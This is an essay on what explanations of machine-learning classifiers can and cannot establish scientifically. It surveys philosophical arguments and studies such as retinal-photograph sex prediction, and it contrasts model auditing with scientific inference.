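Suppose a network detects pneumonia accurately in X-rays from every hospital that tries it, and a faithful explanation shows that it responds to a pale area low in the lung. A doctor might conclude that pneumonia produces such areas. The conclusion may be true, but Oh and Jin argue that a reliable classifier and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify it. The argument has four steps:

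1. Reliability compares the classifier's outputs with the true classes. A good record gives people a reason to believe the next output.
2. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the classifier. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the classifier computes.
3. To get from that description to a claim about how the disease works, a scientist has to assume that the classifier works as the disease does.
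4. Neither comparison tests this assumption, because neither uses any information about how the disease works.

Making the classifier more reliable or the explanation more detailed therefore doesn't help support a claim about the class. A more reliable classifier makes better predictions, and a more detailed explanation gives more detail about the classifier. Oh and Jin apply this even to explanations that trace a network's internal circuits. By claims about structure, they mean claims about what causes what, by which mechanism, and what would happen if something were different. They exclude regularities that only help with prediction.

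### Three ways to be misled

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, ordered from the least agreement between the model and the world to the most. The simplest is DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifiers, which relied on shortcuts that failed at new hospitals. The saliency maps highlighted the lungs and the left-right markers in the same way, so people could not tell from the maps alone which was a sign of disease and which was an accident of the dataset. They also had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

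In the next case, the misleading feature predicts the label at every hospital where anyone can run a test. Suppose sick patients at all these hospitals hold themselves slightly differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the disease and a network that detects the posture would then give the same outputs and get the same test scores. Testing them at another hospital would reveal which one relies on posture only if the correlation broke there. Oh and Jin suggest positioning as a possible real example, because part of it had the same relation to the label in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets.

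A sick patient with a healthy patient's posture would settle the question, but in this case there is none. Researchers would have to edit an X-ray to show the disease with that posture, or find a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the patients that the test scores don't provide.

This case is a stronger argument against relying on test scores than against relying on explanations. A faithful explanation could show that posture was the feature that mattered, and any radiologist knows that posture is not pneumonia. Oh and Jin would reply that this supports their point, because the radiologist's knowledge comes from outside the model. The problem is much harder when the feature is a faint texture that nobody recognizes.

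In the last case, the model uses no misleading feature and gives the right output for every possible input, but it may still reach that output by different steps from those in nature. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) describes two programs that compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program keeps a running product as it counts up to 4. The other counts down from 4, storing each number, and starts multiplying only when it reaches 1. Someone with a perfect description of one program still wouldn't know which method a sealed calculator uses, even if the calculator also returns correct factorials.

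A scientist whose model happened to work the way nature does would learn something true about nature from a faithful explanation of it, but only by luck, because another scientist whose model reached the same outputs by different steps would have equally good evidence for a false belief.

One reply is that developers can build the known structure of the phenomenon into the model. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model can describe the world, but the developers already knew the structure they built in. The constraint applies only to what the developers specified. For example, forcing a network to use only the lungs rules out the left-right markers, but it doesn't determine how the network gets from the lungs to a diagnosis.

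The argument is convincing, but its conclusion is modest. It covers only what two test results cannot establish alone, and few scientists rely on such results alone. Oh and Jin point out that a scientist with a faithful attribution would normally read about the feature's likely role and run further experiments before publishing a claim about a mechanism.

### Possible and actual explanations

Sullivan also thinks the missing evidence has to come from outside the model. In her view, the main limit on how well a model helps people understand a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

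Her main illustration is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin are scattered on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is if just 30% of its neighbors are of its own type.

This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that individual preferences could segregate a city even without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation would give the causes of segregation in real cities. Researchers could not get such an explanation from the checkerboard, however closely they studied the coins' moves. They needed evidence about why people move house, and the limited evidence they have came many years later.

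Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally hard to understand:

- One network detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Another, called Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict 78 medical problems. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups, so the frequency of the tests did not set these patients apart. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
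- The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

The dating-photograph network shows that a classifier can be highly accurate and still provide very weak evidence for the theory people want to draw from it. Its comparison with the melanoma network is less convincing as an argument that opacity hardly matters. Doctors' knowledge of moles supports a claim about melanoma only if the network uses the mole, and it might instead respond to a ruler that doctors had placed beside suspicious moles. Sullivan accepts that people need to know roughly which features a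 network uses, and she expects methods such as saliency maps to show them. The poor results of saliency maps on X-rays suggest that identifying these features is often difficult.

Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that a network doesn't have to resemble a phenomenon to be informative about it. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colors looks less like him than the original, but a viewer who knows how to reverse the colors can learn just as much from it. Scientists similarly need a key for translating facts about a network into claims about the world. For example, if a network classified a mole as melanoma because of its pigment, that fact translates only into the claim that such pigment may be a sign of melanoma.

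Oh and Jin think this view supports their argument. If a network can be useful without resembling the phenomenon, its success is not evidence of a resemblance, and the key has to come from somewhere else. They accept that a network can suggest how-possibly explanations, but think a suggestion needs outside support before scientists should take it seriously. It should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be testable. Otherwise, scientists can't tell whether it is a promising hypothesis or a quirk of the dataset.

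### From a question to an estimate

The claim that a feature tends to occur with a class is weaker than a claim about a mechanism. Freiesleben and colleagues explain how a model can support the weaker claim. They start with a question about the world and then look for a method that can answer it, instead of running a method first and then interpreting the result.

Their example uses data on students in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how grades in Portuguese are related to grades in math. She first fits a straight line:

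predicted math grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has a predicted math grade of 10.46. Each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the predicted math grade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. If the relationship is a straight line, every number in the formula describes something about the students.

She then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. It predicts better, with an average squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for the line. But none of its weights has a meaning like that of the 0.77. The parts of image networks are hard to interpret too. Freiesleben and colleagues show one unit that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They therefore treat the network as a whole and use its outputs to answer the question, in five steps:

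1. Write the question as a formula. Here it is E[Y | X_p], the average math grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade X_p.
2. Check that the ideal predictor could answer it. When the loss is the squared error, the ideal predictor m(x) is the average math grade of students with the attributes x. Averaging it over the students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, because E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]. This step requires knowing how the other attributes vary among those students.
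3. Define the same calculation for any model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a property descriptor. It has to be continuous, so that a model close to the ideal gives an answer close to the right one.
4. Estimate the result from data. The researcher averages the network's predictions for the students with each Portuguese grade. To get more cases, she adds six copies of the data, moving every Portuguese grade up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She considers this realistic because students' performance and teachers' grading vary from day to day.
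5. Estimate the error. Model error comes from using the trained network instead of the ideal predictor, and estimation error comes from having a limited amount of data in step 4.

The network's predictions suggest that math grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only when the Portuguese grades are between 8 and 17. The researcher can be confident about the relationship within that range. The relationship looks weaker outside it, but this difference may not be real, because the confidence intervals there are wide and few students have grades below 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error.

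Step 2 has to average over the students who have the Portuguese grade in question. Suppose half of the students with a 14 in Portuguese study hard, and the ideal predictor gives those students 14 in math and the others 10. The average is 12. If only a quarter of all students study hard, a method that draws study habits from the whole school, as the interventional Shapley value does, would give 11. That number may be useful for checking the network, but the average math grade of students with a 14 in Portuguese is still 12.

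The confidence intervals assume that the training method would produce the ideal predictor on average over many training sets, which nobody can test. The researcher could also have averaged the recorded math grades without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues use the example only as an illustration, and they recommend models for cases where the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future.

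Stating the question precisely also helps with suppressors, such as the gray wall behind the zoo's cows and camels. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish what a feature predicts alone from what it adds to the other features. The wall predicts nothing alone but improves predictions a good deal when combined with the coat, so if someone reports only that the wall is "important", readers can't tell which of the two the score measures.

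### Why pixels are harder

A Portuguese grade is a single column in a table and means the same thing for every student. A zoologist asks about humps and necks, which don't correspond to any fixed set of pixels in an image. Somebody therefore has to translate between these concepts and the pixels that the network receives, which Freiesleben and colleagues list as an open problem.

Averaging is also harder with images because no two photographs have the same pixels, whereas the researcher could find many students with a 14 in Portuguese. To find out how a hump is related to the label, she would need to know what the rest of the picture looks like when there is a hump. A generative model could supply such pictures, but they would only approximate real ones, and learning to generate them may be harder than learning the original classification.

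People could instead mark which photographs show a hump, and the researcher could average the network's outputs over those photographs. But she doesn't need the network if the photographs already have reliable labels, because she can count how many of the humped animals are camels. The network is more useful when a feature is easy to mark but the true class is hard to find. For example, she could use it to estimate how often moles with a certain border are melanomas among thousands of photographed moles that nobody has biopsied. The estimate's accuracy would still depend on how close the network is to the ideal predictor for those patients.

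### When accurate models disagree

Explaining a second network's decisions might give a different result. For example, one network might use humps and the other sand. Two models may differ because their designs can represent different relationships, or because training started from different random weights.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how much models disagree on 24 datasets of tables, such as medical and credit records, not images. It trained five models on each dataset, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It then compared the models only on the test cases that all five put in the same class, an average of 68.3% of cases.

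The study used Shapley values to rank the features in each model by their contribution to each of these cases. It then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

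A smaller experiment added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |

Thackshanaramana B attributes the differences between types of model mainly to interactions between features. Suppose education raises income much more for experienced workers. A tree-based model can learn this, so its score for education depends on the person's experience, while a linear model must give education the same weight for everyone.

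The study used census data to compare a tree-based model with logistic regression on 200 people whom both models put in the same income class. For 99.5% of these people, the two models' three highest-ranked features differed. The tree-based model usually ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression usually ranked years of education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which model the developer had chosen.

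These figures probably overstate how much equivalent models disagree. The models returned the same class, but one may have given it a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. Models with identical outputs on the data would have had identical observational Shapley values, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in the compared models' outputs. The study also used different methods to calculate the scores for trees and for logistic regression. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of comparison was 0.08 instead of 0.26.

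In a further test, Thackshanaramana B trained models on identical data. A tree-based model and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two runs of the same tree-based algorithm had a correlation of 1.00. This rules out differences in the training data as the cause of the gap. The 1.00 correlation comes from repeating one algorithm, so it doesn't show that all models of the same type agree. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and neural networks don't all agree with each other.

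There is less evidence about images. Thackshanaramana B reports a preliminary figure of 32.2% on handwritten digits, close to the 35.4% for tables, but the test was much smaller and omitted the comparison on identical training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures are a better counterpart, because only one of the two accurate classifiers relied on the source tag. Networks of the same design can also differ. The few pixels that were enough for one of Carter and colleagues' networks were usually not enough for others.

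When two accurate models have different explanations, both may be faithful. Both may even help people recognize the class, since a camel can be identified by its hump or its neck. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat either explanation as the only account of the class. If both models are supposed to estimate the same formally defined quantity, such as the average math grade for each Portuguese grade, a difference between their estimates is a sign of model error.

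Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a claim about the class than it seems. Thackshanaramana B proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, there was an 89.2% chance that a fifth would agree with them, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The average therefore helps predict whether another model would have a similar explanation. But if every model learned from horse pictures with source tags, their explanations might all point to the tag.

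### Associations and mechanisms

Freiesleben and colleagues' view is compatible with Oh and Jin's. Freiesleben and colleagues say that property descriptors generally reveal only associations, and Oh and Jin don't count purely predictive regularities as structure. The researcher in the school example still doesn't know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' math, or whether a particular student would have done better with tutoring.

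An association sometimes reveals a cause. Freiesleben and colleagues mention the case in which the features cause the outcome and are causally independent of one another. X-rays don't meet this condition, because pneumonia causes the pale area in the image. If the researcher has recorded the right background factors, such as those that affect both Portuguese and math grades, a partial dependence plot of a model close to the ideal can also show a causal effect. But choosing those factors requires knowing what causes what, and Oh and Jin say a scientist must supply that kind of outside knowledge.

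Even a claim about an association needs some outside support. A property descriptor for photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts could correctly show that sand is associated with the label "camel", but whether the association holds elsewhere depends on how people collected the photographs. The evidence needed for the pale area in the lung also depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
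|---|---|
| The network responds to the pale area | Tests of the explanation, such as editing the X-ray |
| The pale area and the label "pneumonia" go together in these X-rays | A suitable property descriptor of an accurate model, with estimates of its error |
| The pale area and pneumonia go together in other patients | Reliable diagnoses and X-rays from other hospitals |
| Pneumonia produces the pale area by a particular process | Evidence about lungs, such as tissue samples or experiments |

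Philosophers disagree about which of these gaps is the main obstacle to understanding. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan overstates how much machine learning models explain. On Jensen's view, the models find dependencies in real data, but the causal mechanism behind those dependencies remains unknown, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Jensen considers them phenomenological models, meaning that they have empirical support but leave the mechanism open.

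The two terms suit different cases. For the COVID-19 classifiers, part of the association failed at new hospitals, so the link was in doubt. Suppose instead that a melanoma network uses a pattern doctors had never noticed, and biopsies of new patients confirm that moles with this pattern are more often cancerous. The association would be well supported, and only the mechanism would be unknown. Dermatologists could use the pattern to decide which moles to biopsy, but they would need to study the skin itself to learn why the pattern appears.

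## Retinal photographs as a test case

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, come close to this imagined case. Ophthalmologists examine these photographs for disease, but they had not been known to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Researchers at Google then reported a neural network that could tell the two apart.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The patients came from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The AUC for sex was 0.97 both on 12,026 other UK Biobank patients and on 999 other EyePACS patients.

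This score shows that something in the photographs predicts sex, but it need not be part of the retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list some of the ophthalmologists' guesses, including the geometry of the blood vessels and traces of mascara. Mascara would be a shortcut, since it could predict sex in many photographs even if the retinas did not differ.

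### Results at another hospital

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a classifier with software that requires no coding, using 173,819 photographs from 84,743 UK Biobank participants. They then tested it on later UK Biobank photographs and on patients at Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Its AUC in UK Biobank was 0.93. The fovea in the table is the small pit that gives the sharpest vision.

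| Test photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1,287 | 86.5% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The Moorfields patients were older on average (64 rather than 56), were attending a hospital rather than volunteering for a study, and were photographed with a different camera model. Accuracy at Moorfields did not vary with age, but it was much lower for diseased eyes. The result for eyes without foveal disease is fairly good evidence that the association extends beyond UK Biobank. However, it comes from only 144 photographs, and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some patients were in both datasets.

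One UK Biobank photograph also shows how a label can differ from the true class. The person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The classifier predicted the genetic sex, and the test counted this prediction as an error.

### The fovea or the optic disc

Korot and colleagues took the classifier's errors on eyes with diseased foveas as a sign that it relies on the fovea. But those eyes may also differ elsewhere, and other studies found more evidence for reliance on the optic disc, the pale area where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

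Poplin and colleagues asked three ophthalmologists what the heatmaps highlighted, without telling them what the maps were meant to explain. Of the 100 maps for sex, the doctors agreed that 78 highlighted the optic disc and 71 highlighted the vessels. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks that the team had trained only to make heatmaps, so the maps did not explain the network that scored 0.97.

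Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it was 82.9% accurate. They moved a gray square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the output changed. Covering the area around the disc strongly affected the output in 80% of the photographs, and covering the area around the fovea, at the center of the macula, did so in about half.

*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. The AUC was 0.94 when each person's photographs were combined and 0.87 for single photographs. It fell to 0.69 on 649 photographs without the disc. Those photographs also lacked much of the central retina, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the missing disc. An AUC of 0.69 is still well above guessing.

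This evidence about classifiers suggests that the disc, the vessels and the fovea all contribute, perhaps to different degrees in different networks. But it doesn't establish how these features differ between men and women. A heatmap would highlight the disc whether it was larger, rounder or darker in one sex.

### Measurements chosen by specialists

In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and other ophthalmologists in Japan tried to find the difference without explaining a network. They measured about 40 features, including the shape of the disc, the angles of the vessels and the colors around the disc, and combined them in a regression model. According to Korot and colleagues, the model's AUC was 0.78, but it was trained on only 111 images, from people in their twenties. With 40 unrelated measurements and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent differences.

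Later studies by the same group make chance a less likely explanation. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method was 80.4% accurate in people over 40. In the group's studies, women had discs that were more oval, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener area around the disc than men did. The group also combined the measurements into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) for 1,653 eyes from the island of Kumejima.

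The index is somewhat related to anatomy. Men's eyes were longer from front to back than women's, and within each sex, people with longer eyes tended to have a more masculine index. But the correlations were −0.12 for men and −0.13 for women, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the index within each sex. In men, the link disappeared when Yamashita and colleagues took the individual measurements into account.

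Dieck and colleagues published their study in response to the 2020 paper. They agreed about the vessel angles, which they had noticed after their gray-square test led them to look at the disc. They did not find the color difference, but their image processing had evened out color, so this was not a fair test of it.

Two of the researchers' own explanations failed. They marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes of these areas and the distance between them overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. They also suspected that the network detected an effect of having two X chromosomes, because each cell in a woman's retina normally switches one of them off. If so, the network should have had trouble with women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. It still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female.

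Knowing about the vessel angles didn't help people much. Dieck and colleagues taught the rule in an online quiz, and the 210 people who completed it averaged 54% on the test. The angle is associated with sex, but it can't account for most of the network's accuracy.

### From saliency maps to tested hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used explanations only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on new photographs. They worked in four steps:

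1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.
2. They looked at saliency maps, and at photographs that a program had altered to make the network's output more male or more female. The maps highlighted the disc and vessels. The "male" versions had extra vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From this, they wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable differences.
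3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs.
4. They retested nine apparent differences in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests.

The saliency method was Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the checks that randomize a network's weights and labels. Discs and vessels have strong edges, so a map might highlight them regardless of what the network had learned. This weakness matters less here than usual, because a misleading map would only have produced hypotheses that failed the later tests.

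Five of the nine differences were confirmed. The table gives the size of each, measured as the gap between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Hypothesis | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points in men's vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
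| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in men, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

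Every difference shrank in the larger sample, as expected, because selecting significant results from a small sample favors those that chance has exaggerated. Without the retest, Delavari and colleagues would have reported four differences that they could not reproduce and overstated the other five. Even the largest confirmed difference, in the number of branching points, is small. If the measurements follow bell curves, a random man has more branching points than a random woman about 58% of the time.

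The confirmed differences are also less certain than they appear in the table. Branching points, branches and total length all come from the same tracing of the vessels, so they are not three separate findings. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients had both eyes included, and treating those eyes as independent makes the p-values too small. Two of the five adjusted p-values were close to the 0.05 limit, at 0.045 and 0.048. All 500 photographs also came from the Vancouver hospital that had supplied some of the training images.

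The darker area around the disc has the best independent support, because Yamashita's group had found higher green and blue values there in Japanese women. The two research groups used different methods, and Delavari and colleagues got their idea from a network.

### Teaching the features to people

Delavari and colleagues then showed pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs, and asked which eye was the man's. Both groups scored about 52%. After 15 minutes of training on the new features, both scored about 66%.

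This result is about recognition, because people learned to distinguish the classes from visible signs. It does not prove that the named features were responsible, because the training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and people may have picked up other signs from those. A group that received only the practice pairs would have separated the effect of the named features from the effect of practice.

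People's scores can be compared directly with an AUC because both measure the share of pairs ranked correctly. People scored 66%, close to the AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 for Delavari and colleagues' own network but far below the 0.97 for Poplin and colleagues' network. Most of what the best network detects has therefore not yet been identified.

### From photographs to anatomy

Delavari and colleagues counted vessels with a program that traces them in photographs. The program could find more branches in men because their vessels stand out better against a darker background, even if their eyes don't have more. To show that men have more vessels, researchers would need a method that doesn't depend on the color of the photograph.

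Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the retina's layers in cross-section, provides some evidence of this kind. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* finds that women's maculas are thinner than men's, even after adjusting for eye length. Finding this anatomical difference required no classifier. The same study found no sex difference in the density of blood vessels in the macula, although the vessel differences that Delavari and colleagues confirmed were not specific to the macula.

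Networks may be able to use this thickness. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss study in which the AUC for predicting sex was 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional OCT scans. But nobody has shown that thickness explains the results with ordinary photographs.

### Age, cameras and recruitment

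A network that can estimate age could use it as a clue to sex if the men and women in a collection differ in age. Poplin and colleagues' network estimated age to within about three years on average. The men and women did not differ significantly in age in the Kumejima study or in Delavari and colleagues' 500 photographs, so age is unlikely to explain the measured differences.

Differences between cameras are less of a risk here than in the COVID-19 X-rays, whose positive and negative images came from different sources, because men and women usually attend the same clinics. But EyePACS serves more than 300 clinics with several types of camera, and a camera would help a classifier predict sex if its clinic saw mostly men.

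Recruitment can make an eye disease more common among the men in a hospital collection than among the women, and a network could then detect the disease instead of sex. Delavari and colleagues excluded diseased eyes for this reason.

Habits could matter too. In Kumejima, 69.5% of the men and 15.1% of the women smoked. A classifier that returned "smoker" for every man and "non-smoker" for every woman would be right 77% of the time without detecting any effect of smoking. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) found in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that smokers had a much more masculine index overall (0.39, compared with 0.57 for non-smokers), but that the difference almost vanished within each sex. Smoking therefore doesn't explain why the index differs between men and women.

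### Patients with diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the disease looks different in men and women. They selected 2,967 EyePACS photographs, matching the sexes for age, ethnicity, severity and average blood sugar. A network first trained to classify sex in healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.75 on 448 test photographs, compared with 0.72 for a network without that training.

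The matching was good but left some difference in ethnicity between the sexes. A classifier using only ethnicity would be right at most about 55% of the time, while the better network was right 69% of the time. The matching did not cover camera or clinic.

The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues hypothesize that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, and men of proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Unlike in 2023, they did not measure any features or test the hypothesis on new patients.

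The maps only weakly support the hypothesis. Networks can predict sex from healthy eyes, so this one may not have used signs of the disease. Delavari and colleagues say that their earlier maps of healthy eyes highlighted the same areas in both sexes. But their 2023 paper cites a study of sex classification in which another type of network's evidence for "male" came mostly from the disc and its evidence for "female" mostly from the macula. The contrast may therefore have little to do with diabetes. Researchers could test the hypothesis without a network, by counting lesions in each area and following patients to see who develops which complication.

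### Candidate signs in OCT scans

Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, went further in checking whether specialists agreed on what a network's findings showed. They studied OCT scans for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. They trained a network on 46,496 scans from 3,456 patients without giving it any diagnoses, then used what it had learned to sort labeled scans into 30 groups, each containing scans with similar features.

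Two teams of retinal specialists then worked separately. For each group, a team described what ten scans had in common and kept the description only if it also fitted most of another ten from that group. The teams gave equivalent descriptions for 27 of the 30 groups. Of these, 23 related to the disease, and 16 of those showed signs or combinations of signs that the established grading systems don't use. Four other groups reflected the quality of the scan.

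The agreement is good evidence that the features are visible in the scans and not just one observer's impression, although the specialists also saw saliency maps, which may have drawn both teams to the same places. Holland and colleagues also found that the groups predicted disease progression better than an established grading system did. They tested this on patients held back from the same collection, which came from a single eye unit in Southampton, so the new signs remain candidates until someone tests them on patients from elsewhere.

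## What explainability research should aim at

The retina researchers hoped to learn something from their networks that ophthalmologists did not know. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a network might study the same saliency maps to check whether the network relies on mascara. Freiesleben and colleagues call the hospital's task model audit and the researchers' task scientific inference. They believe many disputes about explanation methods come from confusing the two.

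### Audit and inference

An auditor is skeptical of the model and has something to check it against, such as known facts about the class or a legal standard. She may also care about properties of the model that don't correspond to anything in the world, such as its response to an impossible combination of features. A scientist has to trust the model because she is using it to learn something she doesn't yet know. She can use only the properties of the model that she can interpret as facts about the phenomenon.

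Freiesleben and colleagues think a scientist should rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. If a network responds to an unfamiliar pattern in the skin around a mole, an auditor would suspect a shortcut, while a scientist might hope for a discovery. The auditor can rule out the causes she thinks of, such as the camera, but if the pattern is truly new, she has no facts to check it against. Researchers then have to test the pattern on new patients, as the Vancouver team did with its 14 hypotheses about retinas.

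### The model's actual reasons

Explanations should report a model's actual reasons, however strange, mainly because audits depend on them. If a classifier returns "camel" because of sand, an explanation that mentions the hump hides the fault from the auditor. Freiesleben and König complain that many papers treat a heatmap that highlights the object as proof that a method works. Researchers who choose methods this way are fitting them to human intuition, and such methods could make a bad classifier look good. Explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model, including by showing them reasons to distrust it.

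Freiesleben and König also think every method needs a stated purpose, because different purposes can require different explanations of the same output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what would have changed the decision. If she wants to get a loan next time, the answer should leave out her age, because she can't become younger. If she wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, her age may be the most important thing to mention.

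A method's purpose also determines how to test it. Researchers can test a debugging method by checking whether it helps developers find bugs. They can test a method for learning about data by running it on simulated data with known properties. Freiesleben and König also want researchers to specify whether they are explaining the model's output or the target it predicts.

Researchers have shown that small changes to a model can make LIME or SHAP produce almost any explanation they want. Freiesleben and König are more forgiving of methods that can be tricked this way. They reply that a simple explanation of a complicated model must leave something out, and that a method isn't wrong for describing only one aspect. They recommend using several methods that describe different aspects. This is reasonable advice for a developer checking her own model, but an outside auditor has a harder task, because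 a company with a fault to hide may know which methods she will use.

### Why the model alone is not enough

Haufe and colleagues argue that explaining only the function a model computes cannot serve the usual purposes of finding faults, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change in the world, because all three also require information about how the data arose. For example, the zoo classifier's negative weight on the wall corrects for the light. If the two brightnesses were independent and each was related to the class, the same weight would mean that a dark wall was evidence of a camel. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell these cases apart.

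Changing a model's output also doesn't necessarily change what the model is predicting. Suppose a model predicts a genetic condition from a person's behavior. Treating the behavior would change the model's output, but the person would still have the condition. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and others that recommending effective actions generally requires complete knowledge of what causes what, which observational data can't provide. Some methods work with partial knowledge, but they rely on weaker assumptions that still need to be justified.

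Haufe and colleagues say researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. They propose six steps instead:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and well-defined problems.
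3. Design methods that solve those problems.
4. Analyze mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the correct explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

The second step is the hardest to check, because nobody can prove that a formula captures what a user meant. Haufe and colleagues accept this and suggest having people from several professions agree on the requirements. They also accept that artificial test data can't reproduce every real condition, so passing the fifth step is only partial evidence that a method works.

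Haufe and colleagues give three examples of needs that they say no single explanation can meet. A regulator may want to know whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model. A physician may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses so that she can remove the unused ones.

The developer's list conflicts with their demand that methods give suppressors no importance. The list would have to include the zoo wall, because the classifier becomes less accurate without it.

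### Three questions about a skin-lesion classifier

*MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) describes a classifier for skin lesions that was 85.61% accurate on a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs in nine diagnostic categories. The system produces heatmaps and assesses the "ABCDE" signs of melanoma (asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven color, a large diameter and evolution over time). Ilyosbekov reports that the explanations align the model's attention with the criteria dermatologists use. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses the first four signs in sketches meant to help non-specialists notice suspicious lesions and to help doctors talk with patients.

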